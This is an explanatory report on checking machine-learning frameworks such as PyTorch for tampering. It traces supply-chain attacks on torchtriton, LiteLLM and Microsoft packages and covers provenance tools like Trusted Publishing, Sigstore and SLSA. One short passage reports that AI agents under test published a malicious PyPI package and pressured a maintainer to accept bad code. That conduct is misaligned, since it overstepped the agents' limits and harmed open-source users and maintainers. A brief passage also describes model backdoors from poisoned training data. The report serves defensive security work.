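# Verifying that machine-learning frameworks are free of tampering and hidden vulnerabilities

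## What a machine-learning framework contains and what there is to verify

A machine-learning framework is a software library that defines and executes the computations of a machine-learning model. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX are the best known, and almost every AI system runs on one of them or on a package built on one, such as Hugging Face Transformers. Most developers download a prebuilt copy of the framework and run it with access to their models and data.

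Verifying a framework means finding evidence that it is free of tampering and vulnerabilities. Tampering is any unauthorised change to a package between its source code and the user's machine. Vulnerabilities are faults, accidental or planted, that an attacker can use. PyTorch is a good example because Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) describes it as the most popular framework in both research and industry.

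### One line of code, from Python to the graphics processor

The line `torch.mm(a, b)` multiplies two matrices. It is written in Python, which is pleasant to program in but far too slow for the arithmetic of a large model, so the multiplication itself is done by code written in C++ and in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++ for its graphics processors (GPUs).

The call first reaches a binding, a C++ function that checks the types of the arguments and converts the Python objects into their C++ counterparts. The blogger jklincn traced a matrix multiplication by function name and found that its binding is called `THPVariable_mm`. A code generator writes this function. Orenstein (2026), in *How Does the Dispatcher Work?*, explains that PyTorch lists all its native operators in one file, `native_functions.yaml`, and that the generator turns each entry into C++ declarations, Python bindings and routing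 tables. Someone who reviews the repository therefore sees that file and the generator, but not a good deal of the code that is compiled, because it is created only during the build.

The next component is the dispatcher, the part of the C++ core that picks the implementation to run. Every tensor (PyTorch's word for an array of numbers) carries a set of keys such as "CPU", "CUDA" or "Autograd". The dispatcher takes those keys, adds any the surrounding program has switched on, removes any it has already handled, and runs the handler with the highest priority. Some handlers change the call and send it back to the dispatcher without computing the result themselves. For example, autocast converts matrices to 16-bit numbers to speed up multiplication, and autograd records the operation so that PyTorch can later work out the gradients needed for training. Red Hat traced an ordinary operation through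 this process and reported that a typical case involves over 20 intermediate C++ calls between the Python line and the final routine.

That final routine is the kernel, which performs one low-level numerical operation on a CPU or GPU. For matrix multiplication, PyTorch mostly uses kernels from other libraries. An answer in PyTorch Forums' *Matrix multiplication source code?*, which describes an older layout of the code, says that on a CPU PyTorch used its own simple routine for batches of very small matrices and Intel's MKL library for larger ones. On a GPU, it called NVIDIA's cuBLAS or AMD's rocBLAS. Mochi Lab's *From Assembly to PyTorch*, a set of unsigned course notes, also says that PyTorch calls cuBLAS on NVIDIA hardware. cuBLAS then chooses a kernel according to the size of the matrices, and the CUDA runtime launches it. NVIDIA ships cuBLAS as compiled code without the source, so someone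 tracing a matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA GPU can read the source code only up to the call to cuBLAS.

A deep-learning compiler such as torch.compile turns a model's description into faster machine code on the user's own computer, so part of what runs did not exist when the maintainers built the package. In version 2.14, PyTorch (2026) added a GPU component to this compiler that automatically selects the fastest kernel for a matrix operation, so two people with identical copies of PyTorch can run different kernels.

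Counts of PyTorch's code vary. Factory's figures, which come from a machine-generated guide to the repository, are about 570,000 lines of Python, 800,000 of C++, 390,000 of C++ headers and 110,000 of CUDA. They exclude third-party code. *pytorch / pytorch*, an undated count, gives 1.19 million lines plus 0.48 million of tests. No single reviewer will read that much code carefully, and neither count includes NVIDIA's libraries.

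### From the repository to the user's machine

PyTorch's source code is in a public GitHub repository, where anyone may propose a change and the maintainers decide whether to accept it. By the project's count, 487 contributors made 2,995 commits (recorded changes) between versions 2.13 and 2.14. The project still describes its schedule as three minor releases a year, but in 2026 versions 2.12 to 2.15 came out about eight weeks apart. Because the code changes so quickly, an audit of one version starts to become outdated almost immediately.

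The build pipeline, a set of automated machines and scripts, tests the source, compiles it and publishes the result. Under the schedule PyTorch (2026) posted for version 2.13, the maintainers were to create a release branch in the week of 8 June. This branch is a copy of the code that takes only selected fixes from then on. Release candidates then went to a test channel, with the final one due two weeks later and the release itself due on 8 July. Users can compile PyTorch themselves, which takes 30 to 60 minutes and at least 10 GB of disk space, but few have a reason to.

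Instead, they install a wheel, a ready-to-install Python package file that often contains compiled code. PyTorch's release page on PyPI, the Python Package Index, lists 28 wheels for version 2.15.0, one for each combination of seven Python variants and four platforms. They total 9.0 GB, and each wheel for Linux on standard x86-64 processors is about 539 MB. PyPI has no other files for this release, so users who want the source have to get it from GitHub. PyTorch also publishes its releases on its own server, download.pytorch.org, and the version 2.14 wheels for Python 3.15 were available only there.

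PyPI lists each file with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. A notice on the same page describes PyPI as a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them.

Installing a wheel usually also installs its dependencies, the other packages it needs to work, and each of these can have dependencies of its own. The package listing, PyTorch's *torch 2.15.0* (2026), has 14 direct dependencies, including the CUDA toolkit with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's neural-network library cuDNN, and Triton, a compiler for GPU kernels. PyTorch fixes most of the NVIDIA packages to an exact version. It sets only a minimum version for several general-purpose Python packages and no version requirement for two others, filelock and jinja2. Two people who install the same PyTorch wheel a month apart may therefore get different versions of its dependencies.

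Download counts give only a rough idea of how many people this concerns. In early June 2026, pepy.tech's *torch* page showed 86.8 million downloads over 30 days and 1.78 billion in total. PyPI Stats' *torch* page showed 57.1 million for a 30-day period around May. The larger 30-day figure includes build pipelines that download the package again for every test run, so it doesn't measure the number of users. The breakdown by version is more informative. Over the preceding quarter, pepy.tech attributed 13.7% of downloads to the newest release and 5.4% to version 1.10.2, which is a generation older.

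### Four questions about one file

Someone who has just installed such a wheel can ask four questions about it. These are easy to confuse, and a good answer to one does little to answer the others.

Comparing hashes helps establish whether a file is the one that the maintainers published. If the hash of the downloaded file matches the one on PyPI, nobody changed the file in transit. But the comparison is only as reliable as the source of the hash, and an attacker who manages to upload a file to PyPI gets a valid hash for it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how an attacker did this in late 2022, uploading a malicious package under the name of torchtriton, a PyTorch dependency.

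*Did the file come from the published source code?* Maintainers can unknowingly publish a wheel that an intruder has altered inside their build pipeline. The hash will match, and the source on GitHub will show no sign of the change. Smith and Ingram mention misconfigurations in TensorFlow's pipeline that would have let an attacker produce malicious releases this way. To rule out such tampering, a user needs either provenance (the record of which source code and build process produced the package) or a second build to compare against. PyPI had no provenance for any of the 28 files of PyTorch 2.15.0.

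*Does the source contain a fault that an attacker can exploit?* A wheel can be authentic and match its source exactly, and still be dangerous. When someone reports a vulnerability and it enters the public catalogue, it receives a CVE number, which lets everyone refer to the same fault. CVE-2023-29374, for instance, identifies a fault in LangChain, a library that connects language models to data and tools. One of LangChain's components for doing mathematics could execute arbitrary Python code. A CVE number is much stronger evidence of a fault than the lack of one is of safety, because the lack may only mean that nobody has looked. The line "No known vulnerabilities" that PyPI Stats displays for PyTorch should be read with the same caution.

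One thing to verify is that a framework computes its mathematical operations correctly. A fault that produces a wrong number without a crash or a warning is called a silent error. PyTorch, for example, issued version 2.12.1 specifically to repair regressions and "silent correctness issues". Two of the three listed repairs were made by updating Triton, so those faults lay in a dependency rather than in PyTorch's own code. Most silent errors involve no attacker and never get a CVE number, but they still matter for security. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers on AI systems increasingly want to manipulate outputs, for example by lowering a model's accuracy or flooding its operators with false alarms. An attacker could do this with a kernel that computes slightly wrong results in the right place.

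A fault in a framework's source code can be accidental, or somebody can plant it and disguise it as a mistake, for example by leaving out a check on the size of an array. The two can be identical in the code, so an analyst who finds the missing check may never learn whether it was deliberate. Because a planted fault is in the published source, every official copy contains it, and so does every copy that users compile from that source themselves.

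Unlike a planted fault, malware is code added to a package to do harm directly. The program inside the fake torchtriton package, for example, collected user names and files and sent them out. Comparing a package with its source will expose malware added after the source stage, but it will not expose a planted fault.

All three concern the library. A model backdoor is hidden behaviour in the model itself, triggered only when a chosen feature appears in the input. In the standard example, which Smith and Ingram reproduce, a model recognises stop signs correctly but mistakes one with a yellow square on it for a speed-limit sign. Poisoned training data can cause this even when the framework works correctly.

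### Why numerical code is hard to check

Numerical code is harder to check than a sorting routine, where everyone agrees on the correct output, because it is unclear what the code's output should be and the source often does not resemble the formula it implements.

Red Hat traced the operation `logaddexp`, which computes log(eˣ + eʸ). Computing this formula directly in 32-bit arithmetic gives infinity at x = y = 100 instead of about 100.69, because e¹⁰⁰ is too large for the format. PyTorch's kernel instead takes the larger input, m, and returns m + log(1 + e^(−|x−y|)), which is algebraically the same and avoids this overflow. It needs a special case for two equal infinities, because subtracting infinity from infinity doesn't give a number. The kernel implements all of this twice, once for single values and once for several values at a time. A reviewer has to know the algebra to see that the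 code is right, and has to check that both versions agree.

Rounding causes more trouble. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. Around 100,000,000 the gap is 8. The number 100,000,001 does not exist in this format and the processor rounds it back to 100,000,000. Hence

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

while

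(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Both follow the rules of the arithmetic exactly and differ only in order. The effect appears at much smaller values with 16-bit numbers, where 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048. Autocast therefore runs multiplication in 16 bits but sums in 32.

When a framework multiplies two matrices that are 4,096 wide, each entry of the result is a sum of 4,096 products. A plain loop adds them from first to last, whereas a GPU kernel splits them among many threads and then combines the partial sums, and another kernel splits them differently. Because of rounding, these methods usually give slightly different answers, and none is the only correct one. A tester who compares two implementations therefore has to choose a tolerance instead of requiring equality. The test will reject sound kernels if the tolerance is too tight and miss real faults if it is too loose.

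Even the same kernel on the same machine may give different results from one run to the next, because threads can finish in a different order. PyTorch 2.13 added a deterministic option for one of its attention routines so that users could reproduce their gradients. But PyTorch 2.12.1 fixed a regression that made outputs vary on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs when they should not have. A difference between runs can therefore be harmless or the result of a bug, and users cannot tell which from the outputs alone.

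### Where trust could come from

Engineers and researchers have responded to these problems in five ways. The first is signed origin, which gives every package a cryptographic signature and a build record so that users can check who published it and how it was built. The second is rebuilding from source, in which independent parties recompile the published code and compare the result with the official file byte by byte. The third is searching for faults with automated tests that feed the framework many inputs and check for crashes and wrong results. The fourth is proof and certification, which relies on mathematical guarantees about parts of the code or on an outside body that examines the product and is accountable for its verdict. The fifth is containment, which means running the framework in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can read, write or contact, on the assumption that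 some faults will always remain.

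## How machine-learning packages have been tampered with

Since late 2022, attackers have published malicious versions of several packages that machine-learning developers install routinely. In most cases they changed only the file that users download, not the source code, and they nearly always tried to steal passwords and access keys. None of the attacks described here altered a stable release of PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, although two researchers showed in 2023 that an attacker could have done this to PyTorch.

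### An unregistered name: torchtriton

Every night, PyTorch compiles its latest code into a trial version, called a nightly build, and posts it on its own server. In December 2022, the nightly build for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on the same server. PyTorch had not registered that name on PyPI, where anyone can claim an unused name, and someone claimed it and uploaded a malicious package.

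The attack worked because pip, the standard installer for Python packages, searches PyPI even when a user points it to PyTorch's server for a nightly build. PyTorch explained in its notice that PyPI takes precedence when both have a package of the same name, so pip installed the attacker's torchtriton instead of the real one. Security engineers call this dependency confusion. It can happen when a project uses a package name privately without registering it publicly, and the attacker needs no stolen password or break-in.

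The fake package contained a malicious program that read the machine's name, the user's name and the environment variables, which are settings that often include access keys. It also read up to 1,000 files from the home directory and the user's SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines. It sent all this to the attacker inside encrypted lookups of internet addresses. But the program ran only when code imported triton, which PyTorch does not do by default, so some people who installed the package probably never ran it.

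Users were exposed from 25 to 30 December. PyTorch learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on the 30th and published a warning the next day. It withdrew the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton, replaced the dependency with one called pytorch-triton, and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. The stable releases were unaffected. PyTorch's notice does not include the number of installations, so it is unclear how many people had data stolen.

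### A corrected typo and PyTorch's build machines

In 2023, security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan found a way into PyTorch's build pipeline. They reported it to Meta, where PyTorch originated, and Stawinski published an account in January 2024.

When someone proposes a change to PyTorch, GitHub automatically runs the project's tests on the changed code, so the proposer's code runs on a build machine before any maintainer has accepted it. GitHub can supply a fresh temporary machine for each job, but PyTorch also used its own machines, which kept running between jobs, so anything an intruder left on them stayed there. The main protection was a setting that made the tests wait for a maintainer's approval, but only for first-time contributors. Stawinski and Khan got past it by correcting a typo in a documentation file. After PyTorch accepted the correction, the tests on their later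 proposals ran without approval.

SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* reports that from there Stawinski and Khan extracted several sets of keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and several GitHub access tokens, which are long passwords for programs. The tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories in the PyTorch organisation, some of them private, and administrator rights over several. With these credentials, an attacker could have replaced released files or uploaded new ones. An attacker could probably also have added code to the main branch, from which the maintainers make future versions, by using one stolen token to propose a change and another to approve it. Stawinski and Khan did none of this, but added Stawinski's name to the title of an existing release to prove they had access.

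The researchers submitted their report in August 2023, and two months later Meta told them it considered the problem mitigated. They disagreed, and after more messages Meta paid them a $5,000 bounty. They advised the project to use isolated machines that it erases after each job, and to require approval for every proposal from outside. The project had had some warning, because another researcher had broken into a single PyTorch build machine earlier that year and reported it.

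Khan and Stawinski say thousands of other repositories had the same weakness. Praetorian, the security company where Stawinski worked, says the wider research campaign produced dozens of reports and more than $250,000 in bounties. The finding matters for PyTorch because it concerns the framework itself rather than a related package. A malicious wheel released with those credentials would have come from the project's real accounts, so users would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

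### A stolen upload token: LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library and gateway that lets applications call models from many AI providers in the same way. An installation often stores keys for several of those providers, which makes it attractive to thieves. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. These versions collected credentials and files from the user's machine and sent them out.

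According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, the attackers got in with a leaked API token, not through a fault in LiteLLM. The token had leaked through a compromised copy of Trivy, a tool that projects run to look for known vulnerabilities. Until such a token is cancelled, anyone who holds it can upload new versions of the package to PyPI without touching the project's source code. The attackers did the same to telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services.

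The LiteLLM versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. The first user report reached PyPI after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to quarantine the files, which stops people from installing them. By then users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. Accounts differ on the exposure time and the number of downloads, but PyPI runs the index, so its figures deserve the most weight. As with PyTorch, the download count does not measure how many people were affected.

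The figures also show that nearly half of LiteLLM installations were set to fetch whatever version was newest, and the rest a particular older one. PyPI puts the package's normal rate at about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the 152 minutes of the attack, and the malicious versions made up about 46% of that.

The stolen data turned up again in the summer. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A second company, CloudSEK, found a similar number. A domain in the archive shows that the thieves had data connected with that company, but does not show that they got into its systems.

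The LiteLLM and telnyx projects removed the bad releases, replaced their tokens and adopted Trusted Publishers. With Trusted Publishers, PyPI gives a project's build pipeline a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent token to steal.

Two malicious versions of lightning (2.6.2 and 2.6.3) also appeared that spring. The package organises the training of PyTorch models.

### LiteLLM again, through its own pipeline

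LiteLLM made its release process much stricter after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases went through a private repository, the project signed its container images (ready-to-run copies of the software), and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. On 21 October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version, 1.107.0, through this stricter process.

LiteLLM at first suspected a recently patched vulnerability. Two days later Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the attack to a master key that had been sitting in a public repository since May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* sets out the steps from the project's analysis:

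1. On 27 May somebody committed a configuration file containing the key. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled this one.
2. The key opened an experimental LiteLLM platform that proposed code changes on GitHub. The platform did so with the personal token of the organisation's owner, whose rights went far beyond what the job needed.
3. On 10 October the attacker used the key to extract that token, and with it gained control of all of LiteLLM's repositories.
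4. The attacker then ran jobs in the build pipeline that stole the tokens of two more engineers.

The office laptop should still have stopped the release. But earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could trigger a release and any other could approve it, because it wanted to send customers daily fixes. The attacker had enough engineers' tokens to do both. Help Net Security reports that the attacker started the release from one account, approved it from a second, and used a third to delete the pipeline's records, which left investigators with less evidence. A two-person rule protects a project only if the two people's credentials are hard to steal together, and here one break-in led to the theft of all of them.

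The attacker changed LiteLLM's build instructions so that the pipeline took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm. The pipeline then built and signed the malicious software as usual, while the official source for version 1.107.0 on GitHub stayed clean. The build records for the container image named the wrong repository, so a user could have noticed the substitution by carefully comparing that name with the real one, but not by checking only for a valid signature.

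PyPI offered the malicious version from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the container images remained available until 14:20. Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads and put PyPI's quarantine slightly earlier, at 13:20. Socket, another security company, puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 23 million downloads a week, or about 2,300 a minute. By the same calculation as for March, roughly a fifth of installations during this attack were of the malicious version, down from nearly half. The two estimates use different download data and cover different times of day, so the drop may not be real. If it is, one possible reason is that more users had begun to pin their versions.

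This malware ran every time Python started on the affected machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* points out that opening Python or pip to inspect a suspicious installation therefore ran the malware again. The malware also started a second program that fetched new code from the attacker's server and ran it, so deleting the package was not enough. LiteLLM withdrew the release and began cancelling every token connected with its internal systems. Security researchers told users to treat all their credentials as stolen and replace them.

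### Microsoft's packages

Attackers hit Microsoft's open-source projects at least three times in 2026. The first two attacks went beyond machine learning, but they are useful to compare because only one altered the source code.

In May, an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, Microsoft's Python package for long-running cloud jobs, within 35 minutes. StepSecurity, which monitors build pipelines, found no matching source tag, release or pipeline run in Microsoft's GitHub repository. The attacker had used genuine publishing credentials and bypassed the pipeline. The attacker added only 14 lines of Python, which downloaded a much larger program for stealing cloud credentials.

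The Hacker News' *Microsoft restores some GitHub repos* (2026) reports that in June somebody inserted a program for stealing information into the code of 73 Microsoft projects. Microsoft took some of the repositories offline, restored some of them after review, and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded the content.

On 17 November an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives the exposure period as 20:35 to about 21:20 UTC. The package mostly just installs Microsoft's other agent packages, which the attacker did not change, so the toolkit worked normally while the malware ran in the background.

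Like the October version of LiteLLM, this malware ran whenever Python started. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the malware collected stored passwords and keys, read the settings of up to 300 other running programs, and copied credential files for services including Azure, Docker and Hugging Face. It also requested new access tokens from cloud services. Nobody has confirmed that any service issued them, but the attempt complicates the clean-up because changing a stored password does not cancel tokens already issued.

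PyPI quarantined the first version, 1.26.1, and the attacker then uploaded 1.26.2 with the malware in a less conspicuous place. The attacker evidently could still publish after the first quarantine. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, reported that PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes and the second after about 8, and gave an estimate of about 150 downloads. The estimate is based on the package's average traffic rather than a count, but it looks reasonable. At 190,000 downloads a month, or about four a minute, the package would have some 170 downloads in 39 minutes. The attack was therefore far smaller than those on LiteLLM, despite Microsoft's name on the package.

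Eight days later, Microsoft still had not explained how the attacker gained access. Taylor (2026) confirmed in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* that both uploads were unauthorised and that the malicious code was in the published packages, not in the repository, but Microsoft kept the repository offline until it could be confident the repository was safe. Going back to the older version was not enough, so Microsoft told anyone who had installed either malicious version to replace every credential the malware could reach and rebuild the machine from a clean copy.

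### From discovery to removal

Discovery has become faster. Torchtriton was on PyPI for days before the PyTorch team learned of it. In March 2026, PyPI received the first of 13 user reports about LiteLLM after 79 minutes. In October, according to TecnoAndroid, several security companies spotted the malicious version within six minutes. These companies scan new uploads automatically, without waiting for a user to notice something odd.

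Removal has been slower than detection. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM about 72 minutes after the first report in March, and more than an hour and a half after the first detection in October. The companies may not have alerted PyPI at once, so PyPI may not be responsible for the whole delay. PyPI automatically quarantines a package when enough trusted reporters flag it, but quarantining telnyx this way still took almost two hours from the first report.

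Malicious software that is available only briefly can still do a lot of damage if the right person installs it. SANS Internet Storm Center describes an intrusion in May 2026 that began with a malicious extension for a popular code editor, which was available for about 18 minutes. The attackers copied roughly 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories, and OpenAI and Mistral AI were among the companies affected downstream.

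Since most malicious versions disappear within hours, users can avoid many of them by waiting. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that tells the installer to ignore anything published in the last few days. A user with a three-day delay would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM and agent-framework. The same delay would have helped less against torchtriton, which was available for about five days, and people who install nightly builds want the newest code anyway. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them, and it works only if others examine new releases before it ends.

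PyPI also advises developers to keep a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every dependency. The installer then rejects a newer version or an altered file. This protects an existing project well, but developers eventually have to update the lock file. If they do so while a malicious version is available, the lock file would record that version as approved.

### What the attackers changed and what they wanted

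The table shows how each attacker got in and what they altered. It leaves out the PyTorch demonstration, which harmed nobody.

| Case | Way in | What the attacker altered |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | A name free for anyone to claim on PyPI | Nothing of PyTorch's own; the attacker added a package under a name that PyTorch used |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | An upload token leaked through Trivy | The published files |
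| durabletask, May 2026 | Genuine publishing credentials | The published files |
| 73 Microsoft projects, June 2026 | Access to the repositories | The source code |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A leaked master key, then engineers' GitHub tokens | The build instructions, and through them the published files |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | Unauthorised uploads; Microsoft had given no cause by 25 November | The published files |

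Comparing the published package with the official source would have revealed extra code in both LiteLLM cases, in durabletask and in agent-framework. It would not have revealed the malware in the 73 Microsoft projects, because their source contained it too.

Attackers mostly prefer to tamper with the published file because few users ever open a wheel, while a change to the source is visible to everyone who follows the repository, and GitHub keeps a history of it. An attacker who wants to alter the source without stealing anyone's account also has to persuade a maintainer to accept the change, as the person behind the backdoor in the compression tool xz did by first becoming a trusted maintainer.

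AI agents have now tried these methods too. According to disclosures in July and August 2026, agents being tested published a malicious package on PyPI and pressured a real maintainer to accept bad code.

The malware collected credentials or other private data in every attack in the table for which its purpose is known. One reason is that credentials make further attacks possible. PyPI describes a cycle in which thieves search developers' machines for upload tokens, use them to insert malware in more packages, and collect more tokens from the people who install those packages. Machine-learning packages also attract attackers because the machines that run them often have access to paid accounts with AI providers. According to The Vanguard USA, the attacker behind the October release of LiteLLM was testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours to see which AI models they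 gave access to. Criminals with such access can run AI services at the victim's expense. In an earlier attack, also for money, malicious versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, mined cryptocurrency.

No attacker in these cases is known to have altered a model or a numerical routine. Criminals may simply find other attacks more profitable, but the pattern also reflects which attacks are easy to catch. A program that steals credentials has to read files unrelated to its stated purpose and send them to an unfamiliar server, and scanners look for both. A kernel that returned slightly wrong numbers would do neither, so the users and security companies who reported these attacks would have had much less to notice.

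## Checking origin: signatures and build provenance

In most of the attacks above, users installed a file that the maintainers had never built. PyPI, the signing service Sigstore and the Open Source Security Foundation (an industry group that publishes security standards) argue that the best defence is proof of who built a package and how. Thieves can't steal permanent upload tokens if maintainers don't keep any. If maintainers also publish a signed build record for every file, users can reject a file whose record is missing or names the wrong project.

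Recent attacks support the argument about tokens. Nesbitt (2026), in *GitHub Actions security in Python packages*, lists six attacks since late 2024 that put malicious wheels on PyPI. Permanent tokens played a part in four of them. In the attack on lightning, a permanent token had leaked, and Nesbitt concludes that doing without such tokens would have prevented it. The attackers of Ultralytics, telnyx and (in March 2026) LiteLLM stole permanent tokens stored in build pipelines. Short-lived tokens would have helped there too, although an intruder inside a pipeline may be able to take one while it is still valid. By Nesbitt's account, that happened in the other two attacks, one on the data tool elementary-data and one on the AI packages mistralai and guardrails-ai.

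### Pinned hashes and short-lived tokens

A lock file of pinned hashes protects a project only until its developer accepts a new version. Trusted Publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023, makes it harder for an attacker to upload a malicious one. It relies on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023), by the security company that helped PyPI build the system, explains how it works with GitHub:

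1. The maintainer tells PyPI once which repository may publish the package and which workflow, the file of instructions that GitHub follows to build and release it.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token containing those details.
3. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the ones that the maintainer registered.
4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that expires soon and works only for the registered project.

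The maintainer can also require the workflow to run in a named GitHub environment, which can make a release wait for a reviewer. In the elementary-data attack, the project's automation ran an attacker's GitHub comment as a command, and ten minutes later a malicious release was on PyPI. Nesbitt says an environment would have blocked this route. Without one, the attacker could start the real publishing workflow and get a valid token from it.

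### Signatures without permanent keys

Trusted Publishing shows PyPI where an upload came from, but PyPI can't pass the identity token on to users as proof because the token is secret. Users need a signature they can check themselves.

PyPI no longer accepts PGP signatures, which required maintainers to guard a private key for years and users to find out whose key was whose. Sigstore instead uses a new key for each signing. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* describes how the workflow creates a key pair and sends Sigstore its identity token from GitHub. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow. The workflow then signs the package's details with the private key, which it never needs again. The Sigstore project says this leaves maintainers with no keys to manage.

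Sigstore also records the signature in a transparency log, a public, append-only list that anyone can search. The log hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash represents the whole list. If the operator changed or deleted an old entry, the root would no longer agree with the copies that outside observers had kept. Verification fails without a log entry, so an attacker who signs as somebody else's workflow has to leave a public trace, though the trace is useful only if somebody looks for it.

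PEP 740, a Python standard that PyPI adopted in 2024, combines a file's name and hash, the signature, the certificate and the log entry in an attestation. When PyPI receives the file, it checks the attestation and then publishes it.

PyPI accepts two types of attestation, which Martin-Jones describes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. A publish attestation shows which Trusted Publisher uploaded the file. SLSA provenance contains more detail about the build, including the repository, the commit and the workflow that created the file.

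### Following one wheel back to its source

In its technical documentation, PyPI explains the parts of a real attestation for the wheel of sampleproject 4.0.0, a small demonstration package. A user could check the attestation as follows.

The user computes the SHA-256 hash of the downloaded wheel. It should begin with c23e447e and match the hash in the attestation. A match rules out damage or tampering after the upload, but it does not show who uploaded the file.

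The attestation includes a signed statement of the file's name and hash, and the user verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate. If the signature is valid, nobody has edited the statement or copied the signature from another file. But anyone can create a key and sign with it, so the user doesn't yet know who signed the statement.

Sigstore issued this certificate to the workflow `release.yml` on the main branch of the GitHub repository pypa/sampleproject. If the user expected that repository, the certificate rules out an impostor's package and a file uploaded with a stolen PyPI token. The user has to compare the repository name carefully, since a lookalike such as the one in the October attack on LiteLLM is easy to miss. A package from an intruder who got into the real workflow would still pass this check.

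The certificate was valid for ten minutes from 22:37:07 GMT on 6 November 2024, and the log received the signature at 22:37:08. This rules out an attacker who found the key after the certificate expired, but not one who misused it during those ten minutes. The log held 25,232,885 entries at that point, but the user can confirm that the entry is there by recomputing the root with just 12 hashes, which the attestation includes.

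The certificate also contains the address of the workflow run and the commit, whose identifier begins with 621e4974. The user now knows exactly which version of the source to read, but not whether the wheel contains only what that source would produce. This is a publish attestation, so it identifies the workflow that uploaded the file but does not describe the build. The attestation also gives no information about faults in the source.

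PyPI strongly discourages people from programming these steps themselves, because mistakes are easy, and recommends existing tools such as pypi-attestations. ONNX, the project behind a common format for moving models between frameworks, shows its users how to check one of its wheels with a single command that takes the wheel's name and the repository they expect it to come from.

### What the SLSA levels promise

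A build record is only as trustworthy as the system that produces it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, defines build levels that grade how well a build system protects its records, and each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Build level | What it promises | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
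| 1 | A record of the build exists | Forge or edit the record |
| 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | Get code into the build, steal its credentials or interfere with a later build |
| 3 | Builds can't influence one another or reach the signing key | Change the source code or the build instructions |

SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that users at level 2 have to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, while at level 3 they trust the operator of the build system instead. Level 2 is enough to stop dependency confusion, the method behind the torchtriton attack, if users require a provenance record from the right repository, because someone who had only claimed the package's name on PyPI couldn't have produced one.

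Level 3 forbids a build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, reading the system's signing key, or leaving anything behind that affects the next build. PyTorch's build machines in 2023 would have failed the last requirement because they kept running between jobs. GitHub's route to level 3 is a shared workflow that many projects call instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever controls it. Nesbitt notes that Trusted Publishing doesn't yet support shared workflows of this kind. A Python project would therefore have to build in the shared workflow and upload from its own.

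SLSA version 1.2 added a Source Track, which records how a change entered the repository, for example whether somebody reviewed it. Together with a build record, it would let users refuse a package made from unreviewed code, though it can't show that the reviewer understood the code.

### Who publishes attestations and who checks them

Adoption of Trusted Publishing has grown quickly, but the available figures measure different things. About 19,600 projects had registered a Trusted Publisher by late 2024, and PyPI (2025) reported more than 50,000 projects using one a year later. In 2025, more than 20% of uploaded files came through Trusted Publishing, and 17% of uploads included an attestation. vBrownBag's *Episode Followup* (2026) reports that adoption rose from 10% in February 2024 to 36% in June 2026, without defining what the percentage covers.

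Nesbitt's figure is lower and easier to interpret. In May 2026 he scanned the Python projects on GitHub and found about 56,000 repositories that used the standard publishing workflow. Only 22% had moved to Trusted Publishing. The other 44,000 or so still had a stored token, including those for some of the most popular packages on PyPI, such as `six` (896 million downloads a month) and the file-access library `fsspec` (616 million).

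Some major machine-learning packages also lack attestations. PyTorch 2.15.0 has none. PyPI shows that the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, uploaded wheels of version 0.29.0 without Trusted Publishing. PyPI accepts attestations only from Trusted Publishers, so those wheels can't have any. It is unclear whether the current releases of TensorFlow, JAX and Transformers have them, but anyone can check the "Provenance" entry for each file on PyPI. Some smaller projects do publish attestations. Besides ONNX, PyPI's *spacy-transformers 1.3.8* shows one for a package that connects Transformers models to the language-processing library spaCy.

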